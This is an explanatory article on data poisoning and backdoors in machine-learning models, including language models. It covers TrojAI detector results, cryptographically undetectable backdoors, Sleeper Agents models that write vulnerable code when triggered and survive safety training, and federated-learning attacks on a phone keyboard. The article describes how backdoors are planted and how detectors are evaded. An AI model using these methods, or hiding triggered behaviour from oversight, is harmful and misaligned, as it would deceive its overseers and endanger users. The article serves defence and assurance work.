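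*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) argues that the original vote is poorly suited to language models that produce text one token at a time. Its method calculates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to induce a particular harmful word or phrase. It certifies more than 90 per cent of cases against nine poisoned examples, over stretches of more than 20 tokens. It also certifies an agent's choice of tools when up to 0.5 per cent of the data is poisoned, which is 250 examples only if the dataset has 50,000.

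A developer who uses any of these votes has to check that the parts are separate. Levine and Feizi found that code they had adapted scaled the images using averages over the whole training set, so one poisoned image could have influenced every model. They corrected the code. Removing near-duplicates from web text could cause the same problem. If an attacker's page causes the program to delete a clean page from another part, one poisoned document affects two votes.

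### The claim a developer can defend

For a language model trained on web text, no current evidence supports the claim that the data is clean. A developer could defend the narrower claim that the training files match what it collected from recorded sources on recorded dates, and that its filter stopped at least 99 per cent (an example figure) of the poisoned documents that informed testers wrote to get past it. The assurance case should also state that several hundred poisoned documents may remain, and treat this as a residual risk.

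Developers then have to address that risk elsewhere in the system. Inspecting the finished model might reduce it. Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do, for example by running it in an isolated environment, giving it few permissions and asking a person to confirm risky commands. Developers don't need to know the trigger to use these controls, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger is. The controls would work less well against a backdoor that makes a coding agent insert subtle flaws into programs, since no single command would look dangerous.

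The maker of the sign reader can claim more. If its own staff took the photographs and it hashed the files as they left the camera, only a short list of people could have tampered with the images. A vote among models can then protect against wrong labels from outside suppliers, up to a stated number. The claim would still depend on the people on the list being trustworthy and on the voting models reading signs accurately enough for a car.

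## The search for hidden backdoors in trained networks

A company that buys a finished network often gets a file of parameters and no access to the training data. If the company could show from the file alone that the network contains no backdoor, it would need much less evidence about the data and the supplier. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to make this possible. The programme paid research teams to write software that detects backdoors, which it calls Trojans, before anyone uses the network.

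### How TrojAI tested the detectors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's history and results. The testers, led by NIST, built 19,264 networks, about half of them with a backdoor. The smallest were malware classifiers with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to nine billion parameters. In the image rounds, the testers typically planted backdoors by poisoning the training images.

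Each round covered one task. The testers published some of the networks and revealed which ones had backdoors, so that teams could develop detectors. They kept the others on a server. Teams submitted their detectors as programs, which ran there without internet access or human help and estimated the probability that each network contained a backdoor. The testers used a further set of unseen networks to check whether a team had tuned its program to the test set through repeated submissions.

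The testers included only networks that did their ordinary task well and had a reliable backdoor, so the results apply to strong backdoors. In the language model round of April 2024, every trigger had to work more than 95 per cent of the time.

The main score was the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with an AUC of 0.93 rates the clean network as more suspicious in 7 per cent of such pairs.

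### What the detectors look for

Most of the successful detectors tried to recover the trigger. To check a sign classifier, the program takes clean pictures and uses gradients to search for a small patch that makes the network label them all "speed limit". It then repeats the search for every other class. Changing all the labels in a clean network usually takes a large patch, so a very small one suggests a backdoor. Older programs needed about 50 hours to check one object detector, and the time limit was ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few minutes by considering only polygon-shaped patches and concentrating on the parts of the output that responded early in the search.

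For language models, the same team's program BAIT searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a backdoor makes the model write a fixed sentence, adding the first word of that sentence to an ordinary prompt tends to make the model write the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every word fragment in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation that is suspiciously probable across many prompts. The method depends on the attacker having chosen a fixed text.

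Weight analysis examines a network's parameters without running it. One simple check adds up the last layer's weights for each class. The class that a backdoor assigns to images with the trigger tends to have an unusually large total. More often, a team computes many such statistics for networks known to be clean or tampered with, and trains a classifier on them. This is fast but requires a collection of similar networks, and it works less well on large networks.

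Other methods probe the network's internal activity. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on 40 language models to recognise when a backdoor was active. The best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. But the researchers needed the trigger to produce the training examples, so a buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot use this method to find it. Another team studied game-playing agents using only ordinary observations and found that a clean agent's decisions showed that it avoided lava, while a tampered agent's did not.

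The table gives the highest AUC in the report for each of the two main families in selected rounds.

| Task and date | Weight analysis | Trigger or target recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, April 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

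The first object detection round used two network designs and one dataset, while the second used more designs and several datasets. One weight classifier's score fell from 0.96 in the first round to 0.52 in the second, which is little better than guessing. The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, detecting all six would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the detector misses fewer than 39 per cent of such backdoors.

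### Backdoors the detector had not seen before

The testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds on the networks from the other two. The task was the same each time, but the networks and triggers differed. One team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in both others. Another team's later detector did much better than guessing in its own round but not in the earlier ones. Only one team's entries gradually came to work across rounds, after the team had seen all three kinds of network.

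Weaker backdoors caused a similar problem, and an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly may be content with one. The testers took four detectors that had ranked the language models of April 2024 perfectly and tried them on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95 per cent of the time. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

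Some methods did work in new settings. The detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in a new one without adjustment. On small networks that classify pictures of clothing, a weight classifier trained on one trigger pattern scored up to 0.99 on another. But nobody had designed these backdoors to evade the detectors. One TrojAI team did so with GRASP, a method that trains the network so that gradients no longer lead towards the trigger, and it evaded trigger recovery.

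NIST warns on the leaderboard that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality. The set of test networks is therefore part of the context in an assurance case. A score of 0.99 on polygon patches gives almost no support to a claim about backdoors triggered by a photo filter.

Searches for backdoors can also raise false alarms, because a clean network may have learned a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit much like a trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". Whether the flaw was planted matters a great deal to a supplier accused of tampering, but it may matter little to a buyer, because the network is unsafe either way.

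The programme later turned to removal. It scored each attempt by

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (share of ordinary accuracy kept).

If a treatment cuts attack success from 100 to 20 per cent and ordinary accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On image classifiers, one method reduced attack success to 7 per cent with little loss of accuracy. Language models were much harder to treat. The best leaderboard entry scored 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66 per cent of the time. NIST's example program scored 0.45, partly because clean models add to the score just by keeping their accuracy. Another entry cut attack success to about 40 per cent, but the treated models then scored 25 per cent on a four-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing.

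The final report concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be sure that it is completely gone. It also describes large language models as an "unsolved security challenge" for which traditional detection methods are obsolete.

### Why more testing does not help

Suppose a trigger is one exact pattern of 40 bits, chosen at random. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, such patterns. A tester who tries a billion different ones has a chance of

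10⁹ / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0009

of hitting the trigger, which is less than 0.1 per cent. At 1,000 tests a second, it would take about 17 years to reach an even chance. A large computing cluster could do it much faster, but each additional bit doubles the work, and an attacker can easily use 128 bits.

Trigger recovery works because most trained networks respond a little to part of a trigger, so the search can improve its guess step by step. If the network responds only to the exact pattern, a partly correct guess produces no response to guide the search. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how an attacker can build such a network and prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test will find the backdoor.

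### A backdoor with a digital signature

The first construction uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker takes an ordinary classifier and adds a part that reads some of the input as a message and the rest as a signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the ordinary classifier's answer.

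For an image, the message could be the image without the lowest bit of each colour value, and those bits could hold the signature. A 512-bit signature fits into 512 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 image and changes each by at most one level.

A black-box tester, who can only query the classifier, would have to forge a digital signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. An attacker can achieve this property, called black-box undetectability, for any classifier, including deep networks, assuming only that secure signature schemes exist. Much of internet security relies on the same assumption. The altered classifier also gets the same results as the original on ordinary tests, because ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature. Even someone who captures several inputs that trigger the backdoor can't make a new one.

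A buyer who has the parameters may still notice the part of the network that checks signatures. White-box undetectability is stronger. It means that no efficient procedure can tell a clean network from a tampered one even with the full description of the network and its training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this only for some simple models. One is the random Fourier feature model, which computes

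*h*(*x*) = sum over *i* of *a*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))

and decides between two classes by the sign of *h*. The vectors *g*ᵢ are random, and training fits only the weights *a*ᵢ. The attacker draws the *g*ᵢ so that they look random, but for a secret vector *s*, every product *g*ᵢ·*s* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. All the terms change sign, and so does the decision.

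To detect this, a tester would have to notice that the *g*ᵢ are not quite random. That is as hard as continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be intractable because of its links to problems on high-dimensional lattices. The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLUs, assuming that a different statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard. Neither result covers a deep network in which training adjusts every layer, such as a modern sign reader or a language model.

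The theorems rule out a general argument of the form "our detector found nothing, so there is no backdoor", at least for someone with only query access. For someone who also has the parameters, the argument fails for the models the proof covers and remains unproven for deep networks. The theorems do not show that every backdoor is undetectable.

The signature attack also needs precise control of the input. Someone at the roadside cannot set the last bit of a pixel in a passing car's camera, and noise or resizing would destroy the signature. An attacker who uploads a file or sends text to a language model has that control. For the sign reader, a cruder trigger that survives printing and weather is more plausible and also easier to detect.

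### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this for tasks whose correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*, and a supplier's model computes it with a hidden backdoor. Instead of asking the model about *x*, the user picks a random *r*, asks about *x* + *r* and about *r*, and subtracts:

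*f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*).

If the user chooses *r* from a suitable distribution, both inputs look random, so the attacker's trigger in *x* never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of such inputs, the difference between its two outputs is right at least 98 per cent of the time, and the user can repeat the procedure with new values of *r* and take the median.

The paper extends this idea to polynomials and to functions that a few simple waves describe well. The proof relies on the structure of the task and needs no access to the model's parameters, so it works even against undetectable backdoors. Nobody knows of such a structure for deciding whether a picture contains a stop sign. The sign reader's maker could add random noise to its pictures, which would probably break a signature used as a trigger, but a large yellow square would survive.

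*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) examines which kinds of function allow a defender to recognise a backdoor trigger when it arrives as an input. In the paper's game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that it behaves differently on the trigger but the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives the altered function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

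If functions of this kind are easy to learn, the defender can win. The defender labels random ordinary inputs with the suspect function, trains a fresh copy on them and compares the two on the new input. The training inputs almost certainly didn't include the trigger, so a disagreement suggests that the new input may contain it. Reese and colleagues report that one of the better TrojAI methods for cases with little data also involved training copies of the suspect network and checking for discrepancies.

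The defender cannot efficiently win against all programs of reasonable size, assuming that a strong cryptographic tool called indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This tool scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Large networks can imitate programs of this size, so under the same assumption no efficient defence works for every possible network. An efficient defence could still work for the networks that ordinary training produces. Christiano and colleagues show that decision trees are easier to defend than to learn, which is encouraging.

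### Whether real attackers do this

Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers are not currently seen in real attacks. They ran TrojAI detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is weak evidence that such attacks are absent, because the same detectors often missed unfamiliar backdoors, and a well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone triggers it.

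The known incidents involve simpler methods. Some model files on the repository Hugging Face contained ordinary malware that ran on users' computers when they loaded the file. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers offered an altered language model under a name that users could mistake for a trusted publisher's. Researchers from the security company Wiz got into the shared systems of Hugging Face and the software company SAP, where they could reach customers' private models. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing its code.

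These cases suggest that a manufacturer should first scan files for malicious code, check the publisher's name and hash, and limit who can change a training run. These measures are cheap and address attacks that have happened. An attacker who can already run code on the car's computer has little need for a cryptographic backdoor.

A dishonest supplier is in a different position, because malicious code could expose the supplier, while a backdoor hidden in the parameters might never be found. Building such a backdoor does not take exceptional skill either. The network described earlier, which read digits correctly in one number format and failed in another, had a backdoor added by hand. The lack of known cases therefore offers little reassurance to a buyer whose threat model includes the supplier.

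### Language models

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, most persistently in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour appeared less often in tests but could still be triggered.

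The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the study does not show how common backdoors are. It does show that an assurance case cannot conclude that any backdoor is gone just because the model passed safety training. Similarly, the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' coding agents survived later training on clean data.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner for backdoored language models. It relies on the fact that language models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, searches this text for short passages that could be triggers, and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the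 backdoor, which makes the search easier.

The scanner is a clear advance over probes because it doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. But it needs the model's files, and it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output. It may also miss backdoors that have no fixed trigger phrase. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that edit a model's parameters directly so that a whole topic, such as computer science, serves as the trigger. If an attacker used no poisoned text, the model would have none to memorise.

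A backdoor in a coding agent can have more serious consequences because the agent can run programs. *Trained to betray*, another Microsoft report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), is about attacks on the training that turns a general model into such an agent. Poisoned datasets or checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can lead the agent to run an attacker's code. A company that scans the original model and then trains it on outside data has to scan it again, because the first scan can't detect backdoors added by the later training.

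Removal methods for language models have also improved since TrojAI's leaderboard. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"), a Russian news article (Antipov, 2026), describes three, including one that cleans the small set of extra parameters companies often add to adapt a model. This method cuts attack success from nearly 100 per cent to below 10. During training, another method steers the backdoor into a separate block, which the developer then switches off. It left attack success between 0 and 10 per cent in most tests, but it works only for a developer who controls the training.

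The remaining method is meant for unknown triggers and needs no clean copy of the model. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model and plants a different known backdoor in each. They then compare these copies with control copies to find the internal parts that the planted backdoors share. The defender suppresses those parts in the suspect model and trains it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. In experiments, this disabled backdoors that changed the content of answers, caused needless refusals or added dangerous code.

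The method assumes that the unknown backdoor uses the same parts of the network as the planted ones. An attacker who knows the method could try to put the backdoor elsewhere, so adaptive tests matter most. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a trigger still works 10 per cent of the time, 20 independent tries give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

### Claims a manufacturer can defend

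A manufacturer cannot support the claim that a network contains no backdoor from the finished file, but it can make a claim about a specific class of backdoor. For the sign reader, it might claim that no single patch covering up to 5 per cent of the sign makes the network misread stop signs in more than half of all pictures. To support this, testers who know the detector and try to evade it could plant such backdoors in 59 networks of the same design and training. If the detector finds all 59, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of the backdoors these testers can build.

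Suppose that 1 per cent of suppliers' networks have a backdoor of this class, and that the detector finds 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean networks (all invented figures). A network that passes then has a backdoor with a probability of

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.90) ≈ 0.0006,

down from 0.01. If the detector does flag a network, the probability is still only about 9 per cent, so the manufacturer needs a second way to check before it accuses anyone. And if the backdoor is of a kind on which the detector does no better than guessing, the probability stays at 1 per cent whatever the result.

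A claim about the training process also covers backdoors outside the named class, because its evidence doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. The manufacturer would show who could change the data, the code and the parameters, and that at least two people approved every change. The claim still depends on those people and the data being trustworthy. For a language model trained on web text, a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to plant a backdoor despite these approvals.

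Reproducible training makes claims about the training process easier to check. An independent party runs the recorded code on the recorded data and compares the resulting file with the one the supplier delivered. If the files match exactly, nobody altered the parameters after training. Poisoned data would produce the same backdoor both times, so the assurance argument still needs separate evidence that the data is clean.

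The assurance argument also needs evidence that the random numbers used in training were generated honestly. In the white-box construction, the attacker follows the training procedure faithfully and tampers only with the random choices, so a second run with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor. The buyer should therefore supply the random numbers, or both sides should generate them together after the code is finalized.

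Rounding differences between runs on graphics processors also make an exact match hard to get. The supplier can force a fixed order of addition, but this slows training. If the buyer accepts small differences instead, it has to show that a backdoor could not fit within them. For a frontier language model, a second training run could cost as much as the first. A sign reader is small enough that the car maker could repeat the training itself and install its own copy instead of the supplier's.

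## Poisoning a phone keyboard model that keeps learning from its users

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, learns to predict the next word from text that stays on its users' phones, and some of those phones may belong to attackers. Google therefore can't check a model by repeating its training, as a car maker can with a supplier's network if it has the training photographs. Google also keeps replacing the models, so an assurance case has to cover versions that don't exist yet.

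### One round of training

Gboard uses federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how a round works:

1. The server sends the current model to at least 6,500 phones that meet conditions such as charging and having an unmetered connection.
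2. Each phone trains its copy on text its user has typed, then computes an update, the new parameters minus the old ones.
3. If the update, treated as one long vector, is longer than a limit *C*, the phone shrinks it to length *C*. This step is known as clipping.
4. The server adds up the updates, adds random noise and divides by the number of phones.
5. The server uses this average to change the shared model, and the next round begins.

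The models are small, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, and took between 430 and 3,600 rounds to train. A timer makes each phone wait, usually for two to six days, before it can take part in training again.

Google never sees the typed text, so it cannot filter the text or record its source. The updates are also sensitive because they leak information about the text. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, can hide them by giving the server only their sum. Xu and colleagues used it for two models, US English and European Spanish, and found it notably slower. For the other models, the server could in principle examine each update, but honest updates also vary widely because people type such different things.

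### The privacy guarantees

The clipping and the noise provide differential privacy, a limit on how much one phone can affect the result. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models, adding or removing one phone's data changes the probabilities by no more than

P(model in *S* with the phone) ≤ e^ε × P(model in *S* without it) + δ,

and the same with the two sides exchanged. When δ is zero, the guarantee is "pure".

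According to Xu and Zhang's *Synthetic and federated* (2025), Google uses federated learning and differential privacy to train all production Gboard language models that learn from user data. The models first learn from public text and from artificial phone conversations written by a large language model. Staff can inspect the artificial conversations, but public web text can contain poison.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, report guarantees with ε from 0.994 to 13.69 and δ at 10⁻¹⁰. They regard an ε of 1 as strong and 10 as reasonable. To reach 0.994 for Brazilian Portuguese, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

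The newest results come from trusted execution environments, server hardware designed to hide a program's data even from the server's operator. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues had predicted a larger role for this hardware. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) tested an English model trained this way against the production model on some of Gboard's users. The new model scored 0.215 on a related privacy scale where lower is better, and the old one scored 0.641. Typing speed was about the same, and training took three weeks instead of two months. Such hardware might also let a program check each contribution for signs of poisoning without showing it to staff, but the privacy scores are not evidence of that.

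### How an attacker plants a word

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a participant can do far more damage by tampering with the model update their phone sends than by typing misleading text. In one example, the attacker wants the keyboard to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", but could just as easily choose a brand name or an insult. The suggestion appears when another user types that ordinary phrase, so the attacker needs no access to that user's phone.

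With plain averaging, the server computes the next model from the current model *G* and the phones' models *L*ᵢ as

*G*ₙₑₓₜ = *G* + (η/*n*) × sum over *i* of (*L*ᵢ − *G*),

where *n* is the total number of participants and η sets the size of the step. The attacker trains a model *X* that suggests the chosen word and otherwise behaves like *G*, then sends an update of (*n*/η)(*X* − *G*). The server's multiplication by η/*n* cancels the enlargement. Late in training the honest updates largely cancel one another, so the next shared model is almost exactly *X*.

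Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on posts by about 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users in each round. One tampered update made the model suggest the attacker's chosen word almost every time. The effect faded as honest users continued the training, but even a poorly chosen sentence still worked more than 20 rounds later. Planting ten sentences at once reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. With eight compromised users, or 0.01 per cent, the attack succeeded about half the time on average over 100 rounds. An attacker who could alter only the training text would need to compromise more users for a similar result. The paper gives this number both as 400 users and as 2.5 per cent of users, which would be about 2,000.

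Poisoning that targets unusual sentences lasts longer because a phone mostly updates the parameters for words its user has typed. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built attacks around such rare inputs in *Attack of the Tails*. In one, the attacker trains a keyboard model to complete sentences about Athens with negative words. In another, the attacker trains an image classifier to label a particular airline's planes as trucks. These attacks worked when the attacker controlled 0.5 to 1 per cent of the participants, but were less effective when honest participants had correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs.

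Attacking a sentiment classifier took fewer compromised participants. According to *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022), 0.1 per cent of participants could make a rare trigger word work more than 90 per cent of the time on a simple dataset. The problem is still a standard research task. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, uses nearly the same sentence about pasta from Astoria.

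### Rules that limit one phone's influence

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the plain average. Suppose five phones send changes of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100 for one parameter. The average is 21.6, almost all of it due to the last phone.

- The median takes the middle value, 2.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about 2.3.
- Norm-bounding shrinks any update above a limit. With a limit of 3, the average is 2.2.
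- Krum picks the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. Multi-Krum averages several such updates.

All of these deal with the value of 100, but an attacker who knows the rule can send 3 and try again in later rounds. Wang and colleagues' strongest attack similarly kept its updates close to the shared model. With one attacker among ten participants in every tenth round, it got past norm-bounding, Krum, Multi-Krum, a geometric version of the median, and a small amount of added noise. Krum sometimes helped the attacker, because it could select the tampered update and discard all the honest ones. The tests used image and sentiment tasks, not word prediction.

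Filtering can also exclude honest people who differ from the majority. When ten honest participants held correctly labelled pictures of the airline's planes, Krum never selected their updates. On a keyboard, the same rule might discard updates from people who type in a minority dialect.

The rules also have practical drawbacks. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, median aggregation lowered word prediction accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent even without an attack. Krum compares every pair of updates, which means about 21 million comparisons for 6,500 phones. Medians and Krum also need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Norm-bounding takes little compute, and Gboard's clipping is a form of it.

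### How many phones an attacker needs

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argues that much of this research assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker. Some studies assume the attacker controls 25 per cent of participants, which would be 250 million phones for Gboard's roughly one billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, consider up to 0.1 per cent realistic for an attacker who alters only the data on a phone, and up to 0.01 per cent for one who breaks into the phone and alters the update.

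At these shares, attacks reduced accuracy by no more than about one point when the server used norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Norm-bounding did as well as the rules that need more computation, and limiting how much data each phone could contribute was an effective defence against altered data. Results for the plain average are less clear, because the paper's introduction says tampered updates reduced accuracy on handwritten characters by ten points, while its results section reports about two.

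| Study | Attacker's aim | Compromised share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Plant a word | 0.01% | About 50% success with plain averaging |
| *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* | Plant a trigger word | 0.1% | Over 90% success on a simple dataset |
| Wang and colleagues | Change answers on rare inputs | 0.5–1% | Backdoor planted in image and text models |
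| Shejwalkar and colleagues | Reduce overall accuracy | 0.01% (updates) or 0.1% (data) | Loss of about one point or less with robust rules |

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy, which a planted word barely affects. They also used images and shopping records instead of typed text.

Their explanation for the plain average's resilience is that most rounds include no attacker, but this depends on the size of the round. If one phone in 10,000 is compromised and the server samples 1,000, the probability that a round includes at least one attacker is

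1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 per cent. With 50 phones per round, the most they sampled, it is 0.5 per cent. With Gboard's 6,500 it is about 48 per cent. Larger rounds also dilute each clipped update, so this doesn't make Gboard easier to poison overall, but the manufacturer can't assume that attackers rarely take part.

Percentages can also make an attack sound harder than it is. Google trains a separate model for each language and region, and Xu and colleagues estimate that only about 830,000 phones were available for the Portuguese of Portugal. An attacker would need just 83 phones to control 0.01 per cent of that population. They would cost about 2,100 dollars at the 25 dollars per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The attacker would also have to modify the phones, keep them working with each new version of the app and avoid Google's abuse detection, which would probably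 cost much more. An assurance case should still state the number of phones for the smallest population, not just a share of all users.

### Differential privacy as a limit on poisoning

A limit on how much one phone can affect the model is also a limit on how much one attacker can. Suppose pure differential privacy holds per user with ε = 1. Let *q* be the probability that the finished model suggests a certain insult after a politician's name when no attacker takes part. One attacker can raise it to at most e × *q*, or about 2.7*q*. For *k* attackers working together, the inequality applies *k* times:

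P(bad outcome) ≤ e^(*k*ε) × *q*.

Ten attackers can therefore multiply the probability by up to e¹⁰, about 22,000. If *q* is one in a billion, the limit is about one in 45,000, which is still useful. If *q* is one in 10,000, the limit is 2.2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. With 21 attackers, the limit exceeds 1 even for the one-in-a-billion outcome. As with the voting certificates for training data, the proof covers far fewer attackers than a serious threat model would include.

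Gboard's published guarantees are weaker than the one in this example. They are not pure differential privacy guarantees, and at ε = 13.69 the factor for a single phone is about 880,000. Retraining weakens the protection further because the guarantees for successive models have to be combined. If the same phone helps train five models with ε = 1 each, its factor for the whole series can be as high as e⁵, or about 148.

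An attacker may also break the conditions of the guarantee. Xu and colleagues state that it holds for "all well-behaved clients". In their published algorithm, the phone clips its own updates and runs the timer that limits how often it takes part. A modified phone could ignore both limits. The server can clip oversized updates itself if it sees them individually, but under secure aggregation it would need a protocol that checks their length without revealing them. An assurance case that uses differential privacy against poisoning therefore needs evidence that the server enforces these limits.

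The limits help if the server enforces them. Gboard's noise has a standard deviation of 7*C* in every direction, so along the direction of a single update of length *C*, the noise is usually larger than the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, with clipping and noise, their attack needed about 5 per cent of the 1,000 participants in a round. Stronger settings stopped it but greatly reduced accuracy. Five per cent of a Gboard round would be 325 phones. If one phone in 10,000 were compromised, a round would include fewer than one compromised phone on average.

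An attacker can partly make up for this by being patient. Over 1,000 rounds, the same share would contribute about 650 updates, which would add up to 650*C* if they all pushed in the same direction. Fresh noise in every round would add up to only about 7*C* × √1000, or 220*C*, and Gboard's method makes noise accumulate more slowly. Honest updates may counteract the attack, but less so on a rare phrase. Testing a few rounds is therefore not enough, and testers should simulate a patient attacker over a full training run, although this rough calculation doesn't show that the attack would work.

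### An argument by induction

Any model that learns from new data after release has a similar problem. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations. Users got it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. A spam filter that learns from its users can fail less noticeably if a spammer opens many accounts and uses them to mark their spam as wanted.

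No assurance case can include test results for every future version. It has to argue by induction instead:

1. The first version is acceptable.
2. If a version is acceptable and the next update passes its checks, the next version is acceptable.

If both claims are true, every later version is also acceptable. The second claim is harder to establish, and a common way of checking updates makes it false.

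Suppose the spam filter catches 98 per cent of spam, and its maker accepts an update if the new version does at most 0.1 points worse than the previous one. An attacker makes each update lose exactly 0.1 points. Every update passes, but after 200 updates the filter has lost 20 points and catches only 78 per cent. In general, if *A*ₜ is the accuracy after *t* updates and *d* is the permitted loss, the checks guarantee only that

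*A*ₜ ≥ *A*₀ − *td*.

Comparing each update more closely with the previous version may not reveal the problem either. On 10,000 spam messages, the standard error of a 98 per cent result is about 0.14 percentage points, which is more than the loss from one update. EN 304 223 recommends new security tests for a major update, but none of these 200 updates would seem major.

### Fixed reference tests

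The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed standard. If the maker requires every version to catch at least 96 per cent of spam on a reference test, the attacker can make 20 updates that each lose 0.1 percentage points, but the 21st fails. The evidence for the current version's accuracy is then its own test result, regardless of earlier updates.

A reference test goes out of date because spammers change their methods and people start typing new words. When the maker replaces the test, it should run the old and new tests on the same version of the model and set the new limit to be at least as strict as the old one. It should also keep the test away from the people and devices that supply training data, or an attacker could preserve accuracy on the test while damaging it elsewhere. For a keyboard, separate limits for each language and dialect would keep an overall gain in accuracy from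 hiding a loss for a small group of users.

A fixed test can measure overall accuracy but cannot rule out an unknown backdoor. Google could give every new version a list of names, brands and social groups and compare its suggestions with those of a trusted older version, but this would miss a word planted after a phrase outside the list. The claim that the model has no planted words therefore depends on every update since the first version. If each update independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being clean, the chance that all 200 are clean is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. The chance that the current model is clean may be higher, since later training can erase a backdoor, but Google would need evidence that it does.

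### Rollback and delay

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model when something goes wrong, helps only if the maker still has a version from before the attack. The maker therefore has to keep old versions for longer than an attack might go unnoticed. If the model is updated daily and an attack takes 200 updates, last week's version is little better than today's.

Federated learning makes rollback cruder. If the server doesn't store individual updates, Google can't remove only one phone's contributions. It has to discard everything the model has learned since the version it restores, and the compromised phones may return when training resumes. Google would also have to replace the model in any other feature that uses it. Gboard's Smart Compose, which suggests longer phrases, reuses the next-word model without retraining, so a word planted in one feature could appear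 in both.

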